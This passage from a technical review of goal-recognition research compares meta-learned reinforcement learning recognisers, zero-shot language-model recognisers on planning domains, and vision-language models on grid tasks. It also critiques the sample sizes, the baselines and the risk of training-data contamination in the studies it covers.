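| F-score, 30% observed, two or three goals | 1.00 | 1.00 |
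| PointMaze: rounds per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
| F-score, 1% observed, two goals | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| F-score, 1% observed, three goals | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| F-score, 3% observed, two or three goals | 1.00 | 0.90 |

### How new were the environments?

The MiniGrid test hardly involves a new layout. The starting policy was trained on a 9-by-9 grid with up to four lava tiles and a goal that moved at random. The test used the same grid without lava, which was one of the training conditions. The grid has only 49 free cells, so training had probably included the test goals as well.

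PointMaze does test recognition on a held-out map. The training mazes measured between 6 by 6 and 9 by 9 cells and had various obstacles, while the test maze measured 11 by 11 and had four rooms. But there is only one test maze, with three goal positions. A conveniently placed doorway could make it easier than most mazes, so two problems on each of ten mazes would be more informative than twenty problems on one.

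Meta-AURA requires the old and new environments to share the same states and actions, so it could adapt to a moved wall but not to a new tool.

### Nine right against four right

On the two-goal PointMaze problems, the paper reports a score of 0.90 for Meta-AURA, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and 0.40 for DRACO, with a standard deviation of 0.52. These deviations match ten problems each, so Meta-AURA got nine right and DRACO got four. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The three-goal problems had the same result, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But all the problems draw on the same three goals, so one badly trained DRACO policy could have caused many of the errors.

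A ball takes about 80 steps to cross such a maze, so 1% of the path is about one step. With one step observed, DRACO did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time with two goals. With two or three steps it got nine out of ten right, so its policies were of some use. Meta-AURA has a clear advantage only when almost none of the path has been observed.

Meta-AURA's advantage over DRACO may come from starting all its policies from the same weights, which would make them easier to compare. Two policies that start from different random weights can differ in ways unrelated to the goal, such as how hard they push the ball, and with a single observed step such a difference can determine which goal is recognised. Policies with a common start share more of these traits, which then cancel out in the comparison. A lack of practice is unlikely to explain DRACO's weaker results, because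 its policies had reached high rewards after about 200 rounds and then trained for hundreds more. If the shared start does explain the advantage, training on varied mazes may not be necessary. A simple control would start all the policies from one that had trained on a single maze.

The same control would suit small updates. After one wall moves, the old policy for reaching A is still right in most of the maze, so it is the obvious starting point for the new one. Elhadad and colleagues compared their starting policy only with training from scratch.

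### How much practice does it save?

Meta-AURA's policies reached high rewards after about 10 rounds in both environments, while DRACO's took about 100 in MiniGrid and 200 or more in PointMaze. This is good evidence that meta-learning speeds up learning to act. It is less certain that meta-learning also reduces the training needed for recognition, because the F-scores come from policies with 100 or 500 rounds of further training, and there are none for policies after 10 rounds.

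In MiniGrid, comparing 100 rounds with 350 may also exaggerate the difference. DRACO's policies were earning similar rewards after about 100 rounds, so they might have recognised goals just as well then. But high reward is an imperfect guide to recognition. On the robot arm, the shared policy recognised every goal long before it had finished learning to act, while in PointMaze DRACO's policies acted well but still failed at recognition with one observed step. Plotting the F-score against the number of rounds for both recognisers would show how large the difference is.

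The meta-training took another 150 rounds in MiniGrid and 50 in PointMaze. Each of these rounds takes more computation than an ordinary one because it trains copies in several environments. If one took as much computation as 20 ordinary rounds, the MiniGrid meta-training would equal 3,000 ordinary rounds. Saving 250 rounds per goal would make up for this after 12 goals. That much preparation is reasonable for an operator whose layout changes every week, but not for one who expects a single renovation.

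Meta-AURA also learns each new layout separately for every goal, so with five goals, five copies of the starting policy must each learn where the same wall is. Training one goal-conditioned policy for the new environment would avoid this repetition. The researchers mention this alternative and plan to combine it with Meta-AURA.

### Why not compute the costs?

All this practice takes place in a simulator of the new environment. Whoever builds the simulator has to know where the walls are, and could use that knowledge to set up a cost-based recogniser in seconds. Elhadad and colleagues left the planner out of the PointMaze test because it works only with discrete states. However, Masters and Sardina's formula needs only positions, and an 11-by-11 maze is easy to treat as a grid. Without a comparison with a cost-based recogniser, it is hard to say whether a learned policy adds anything on a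 new map.

A learned policy might help, for two reasons. The policy accounts for the ball's speed and the force on it, so a single step contains more information than a position alone. And some environments, such as a robot arm among obstacles, have a simulator but no simple grid of costs. Neither reason matters much for a person walking through a building.

There is no zero-shot result for Meta-AURA on a new layout, and in PointMaze its design seems to rule one out. The policy receives the ball's position and speed but not the goal, so before further training all the candidate goals have the same policy and the same score. A zero-shot recogniser of this type would need a policy that receives the goal and a picture of the walls and has trained on many mazes.

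### A shared set of tests

The comparison in which GC-AURA failed in the mazes comes from a toolkit that Shamir and colleagues released in 2025 to make such results easier to reproduce. One part, gr-libs, contains GRAQL, DRACO, GRAML and GC-AURA, and the other, gr-envs, contains the environments. Both work with Gymnasium, a widely used standard for reinforcement learning environments. The tests use three to nine new goals at a time and show the recogniser 30%, 50%, 70% or all of each path. The partial paths are either the start of the full path or a sample of it.

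Mirsky co-wrote the papers on all the recognisers in this section, so common tests are useful because other groups can now use them to check the recognisers. But the toolkit's tests change only the goals. A layout test could start with the four-room maze, close a doorway, and keep the goals where they are. The recognisers would then get 0, 10, 100 and 500 rounds of practice on the new maze, with a separate score for paths that used to go through the doorway.

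## Language models given a description of the environment

A policy learned in a simulator needs more training when a wall moves, but a language model might not, because its prompt can describe the whole environment. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, using four models with no special training for goal recognition.

### The environment as text

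Their prompt assigns the model the role of an expert in goal recognition and then gives it:

- the rules of the domain, with the conditions and effects of every action
- the objects and the initial state
- the candidate goals
- the observed actions, in order

The model has to score each goal so that the scores add up to 1, then list the goals tied for the highest score and explain its reasoning. The prompt contains no solved examples.

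An operator can update this environment by editing the text. To close a road in Driverlog, the operator deletes the fact that links the two places. To add a 23rd block in Blocksworld, which GRNet could not handle, the operator adds its name to the list of objects and a few facts about its starting position. A network trained on one map has the old walls encoded in its weights, but a language model reads the current description every time, so it doesn't need retraining. It may still overlook the edit or misjudge its consequences.

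Landmark-based recognisers are the natural comparison because they work from the same description and handle the same updates. Gusmão and colleagues used one that, like LGR, counts landmarks. They did not run GRNet, although it covers two of their domains.

### Accuracy and the number of goals returned

The problems come from a public benchmark and cover four domains. Blocksworld has about 20 candidate goals per problem, while Driverlog and Dock-Worker Robots have about seven. Plans in Dock-Worker Robots average 52 actions. Campus is easy, with two goals and about five actions per plan. Partial observations are samples from the whole plan.

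The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 (OpenAI's best model at the time) and two small models with downloadable weights, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. These are the results over all four domains, with 10%, 50% and 100% of the actions observed:

| Recogniser | Accuracy | Precision | Goals returned | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark-based | 45 / 69 / 99% | 39 / 64 / 89% | 1.3 / 1.1 / 1.2 | 3 seconds |
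| GPT-OSS | 67 / 77 / 97% | 28 / 54 / 94% | 4.9 / 2.7 / 1.3 | 2 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 / 45 / 79% | 15 / 32 / 66% | 4.6 / 1.7 / 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 44 / 36 / 45% | 16 / 23 / 32% | 4.1 / 2.0 / 1.8 | 10 seconds |
| Qwen3.5 | 3 / 7 / 25% | 3 / 6 / 24% | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.3 | 8 to 10 minutes |

The two small models ran on a single older graphics card, so their times say little about the models themselves.

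Accuracy by domain, with 10%, 30%, 70% and 100% of the actions observed, was:

| Domain | Landmark-based | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 44 / 56 / 84 / 100% | 63 / 63 / 80 / 99% | 53 / 37 / 54 / 77% | 44 / 30 / 34 / 41% |
| Campus | 87 / 87 / 100 / 100% | 93 / 87 / 87 / 87% | 93 / 93 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Driverlog | 45 / 60 / 93 / 100% | 65 / 70 / 95 / 100% | 44 / 42 / 74 / 96% | 45 / 31 / 48 / 46% |
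| Dock-Worker Robots | 38 / 64 / 90 / 93% | 74 / 79 / 90 / 93% | 25 / 24 / 31 / 54% | 36 / 25 / 26 / 25% |

(Campus has only 15 problems at each level, so one problem is worth almost seven points.)

GPT-OSS seems to beat the landmark-based recogniser when observations are few, but accuracy here counts an answer as right if the returned goals include the true one. In Blocksworld with a 10% sample, GPT-OSS returned 6.6 goals on average and the landmark-based recogniser returned 1.3. Precision corrects for this because it equals the expected accuracy of picking one of the returned goals at random. In the same test, GPT-OSS had a precision of 20% and the landmark-based recogniser 38%. Averaged over all domains, GPT-OSS's precision was higher only when it was given the complete plan.

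Recognizing the goal of a complete plan requires careful tracking of the state but almost no inference about intentions, because one can work out the state after the last action and check which candidate goal is true in it. GPT-OSS often explained its answers this way, by counting how many facts of each goal held after the observed actions.

GPT-4o's precision doesn't support Gusmão and colleagues' argument that its knowledge of familiar domains is enough when observations are few. They base the argument on its accuracy, which matches the landmark-based recogniser's in those cases. But with a 10% sample in Blocksworld, GPT-4o's precision was 14%, compared with 38% for the recogniser. In Dock-Worker Robots its precision was 13% even with the complete plan, no better than guessing among seven goals.

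Qwen3.5's scores mostly reflect missing answers. The model often reasoned for thousands of words and then gave an empty or badly formatted answer. In Driverlog, it was right 81% of the time with a 70% sample of the plan but never with the complete plan, for which it returned almost no goals.

### Why a small model beat GPT-5.4

GPT-OSS wrote between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem on average, while GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. The required list of scores and explanation must account for much of the GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o output, so GPT-5.4 probably did little reasoning before it answered. Gusmão and colleagues asked for the scores before the explanation so that the explanation could not influence them, but GPT-OSS could reason at length before writing either. The comparison is therefore partly between long and short reasoning, and GPT-5.4 might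 do much better if it reasoned for longer.

In one of GPT-5.4's errors, the agent put block U on T and then C on U, which completed one of the candidate goals, a tower that reads CUT from top to bottom. GPT-5.4 preferred the goal CURT, on the grounds that the agent was still building. It did not account for the fact that CURT needs R between U and T, so the agent would have had to take its tower apart. A cost-based recogniser would count the first steps as wasted effort on the way to CURT.

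The prompt also doesn't mention that actions may be missing from the list, so a partial plan can look impossible. For example, the agent may appear to pick up two blocks in a row with one hand. In one such case GPT-OSS gave all 21 goals the same score because the actions broke the rules, and in another Qwen3.5 refused to continue. The landmark-based recogniser is unaffected because it only counts landmarks. Adding a sentence about missing actions to the prompt might raise the models' scores, and it would be worth testing this before drawing conclusions about how well they use evidence.

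### Zero-shot in a familiar domain

A zero-shot test can still use domains that appeared in the models' training data. Blocksworld has been in textbooks and papers for decades, and Driverlog resembles many other delivery problems. The benchmark dates from 2017, so its problems and answers may have been in the training data too. GPT-4o's low scores make it unlikely that it had memorised the answers, but the training data for all the models probably included a lot of text about stacking blocks.

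Nobody appears to have published a test of language models as goal recognisers in a renamed or altered planning domain. Gusmão and colleagues leave renaming to future work, so their results don't show whether the models use the description in the prompt or information about the domain from their training.

The nearest evidence is about planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains, then tested them again with every name replaced by a random string. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks with the original names and 152 with the random strings, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and 231. Renaming doesn't affect an ordinary planner, so these drops measure how much the models relied on familiar words.

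Renaming a domain may not make it unfamiliar to a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it consistently recognised Blocksworld and three other renamed domains from their structure alone. This may not have helped it much, since the renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in those four domains and by seven in the four it never recognised. This suggests that the strongest models can plan from an unfamiliar description, but no one has yet tested whether they can recognise goals from one.

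Changing the rules would be a harder test than changing the names, because prior knowledge would point to the wrong answer. One suitable test is the grid on which Su and colleagues swapped the keys between two rooms. The prompt would list the new positions of the keys, and a visit to Room 1 should then point to the second goal instead of the first. For Driverlog, one could keep the observed actions, delete a road, and check whether the answer changes when it should. At about two cents per prompt for GPT-5.4, a thousand pairs of prompts would cost around $40.

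### When the agent is wrong about the environment

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, generated new problems in five standard domains, which rules out memorised answers but keeps the familiar names. They also test whether a model can recognise the goals of an agent with false beliefs about its environment, which can matter after an update. A simulated person makes a plan while wrongly believing two to four extra facts about the initial state. The prompt contains the real initial state, the one the person believes in, the complete plan and some of the person's goals. The model has to name the remaining goals without a list of candidates.

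The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, named exactly the hidden goals in 56% of the Rovers problems, 45% in Driverlog, 27% in Blocksworld, 25% in Childsnack and 15% in Satellite. Slightly rewording the prompt lowered the Driverlog figure to 33%. These percentages exclude problems the model did not finish, about a third of them in Rovers.

A model can hardly succeed by guessing without a list of candidate goals, so the scores are not comparable with those of Gusmão and colleagues. Some problems may also have no clear answer. If a truck delivers a package to the harbour and stays there, the plan alone may not show whether the truck's final position was a goal or a side effect. Sikes and Sreedharan did not test a conventional recogniser or a version in which the person's beliefs were correct. Either would help show how much of the difficulty comes from the false beliefs.

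### New grids as pictures

None of these planning domains is a map with walls. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, on randomly generated 10-by-10 grids, each with up to 20 obstacles and eight coloured objects. A simulated person wants to place two of the objects side by side. The model sees a picture of the grid with the person's path so far and chooses between two answers to a question, such as which object the person will pick up next.

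On 300 questions where guessing would score 50%, GPT-5.2 scored 50.7%, with or without extended reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 68.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.7%. A zero-shot model can therefore infer goals on grids it has never seen, but success depends heavily on the model. Misreading the picture may explain some of the errors but probably not all of them, since GPT-5.2 scored only 57.3% when it received the positions as text, together with a method for comparing several hypotheses.

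Zhang, Lu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which went from 37.7% to 95.0%. The training needed no labelled goals. The model proposes several goals with probabilities, and a planner calculates how likely the observed actions would be under each. The reward is

reward = average of (log likelihood + log prior) + entropy

The average is weighted by the model's own probabilities, and the entropy is higher when these are more even. In the corridor example from the beginning, the observed steps had likelihoods of 0.98 for goal A and 0.5 for goal B. If we leave out the equal priors, a model that is certain of A gets a reward of −0.02, and one that splits its probability evenly gets 0.34. The highest reward, 0.39, goes to probabilities of 0.66 and 0.34. The cost formula gives the same probabilities, so the model in effect learns to produce the planner's answer without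 running the planner.

The test grids were new, but they came from the same generator as the 800 training episodes, and the simulated person moved in the same way. The 95% is therefore comparable to ToMnet's success on new mazes from a familiar generator. There is no score for the planner alone, so the accuracy lost by using the shortcut is unknown.

A second test used simulated apartments, where a helper infers a person's goal and fetches objects. The paper's main text describes the training and test apartments as different, but its appendix lists apartment 3 in both sets. Only apartment 6 was new, and the paper doesn't score it separately. Tasks finished 19.1% faster with help from one of the trained models than without help, compared with 17.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training. The test had only 16 episodes, so this small difference is weak evidence that the trained model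 is better.

### An observer that chooses where to look

In the tests so far, the recogniser cannot choose what it observes. A security robot, however, could move to get a better view. In *Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied goal recognition on grids where the observer moves around and sees only part of the map.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues' recogniser keeps a probability for every combination of the agent's position, its goal and its type of behaviour, such as avoiding walls. After each step, it predicts where the agent would go under each combination and compares the predictions with the observation. Normally a person writes the rules for these predictions. They replaced the rules with a vision-language model, which receives a picture of the grid and a description of the goal and type, and predicts the next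 action. They first trained the model on paths labelled with goal and type, so it is not zero-shot.

They ran 1,535 tests on grids of three sizes, with the observer starting three, five or seven cells from the agent. The score rewards early and lasting confidence in the right goal. These are unweighted averages over the nine combinations of size and distance:

| Observer | Average score |
|---|---|
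| Hand-written predictions | 30% |
| Vision-language model whenever the agent is visible | 26% |
| Vision-language model only when it is also confident | 30% |
| Observer's movements learned by reinforcement learning | 31% |

The vision-language model lowered the score unless the recogniser ignored the model's uncertain predictions, and even then it only matched the hand-written rules. Learning where to look gave the best result in some of the harder cases, such as 27% against 25% on the 12-by-12 grid with a starting distance of seven. Each combination has only about 170 tests, so a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. A learned model of the agent would be more useful where nobody can write good rules for its behaviour, but these grids are simple enough for hand-written rules to work.

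The paper mentions separate layouts for validation during training but does not explicitly state that the final test layouts were new. A new layout would change the input picture, so the model could run on it without retraining. But all the layouts came from the same generator, so the scores don't measure how well the model would do on grids built another way.

General-purpose models have improved quickly at acting in unfamiliar environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The best models scored below 1% on it in March 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. But the player is discovering its own goal, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can infer another agent's goal from a few observed steps.
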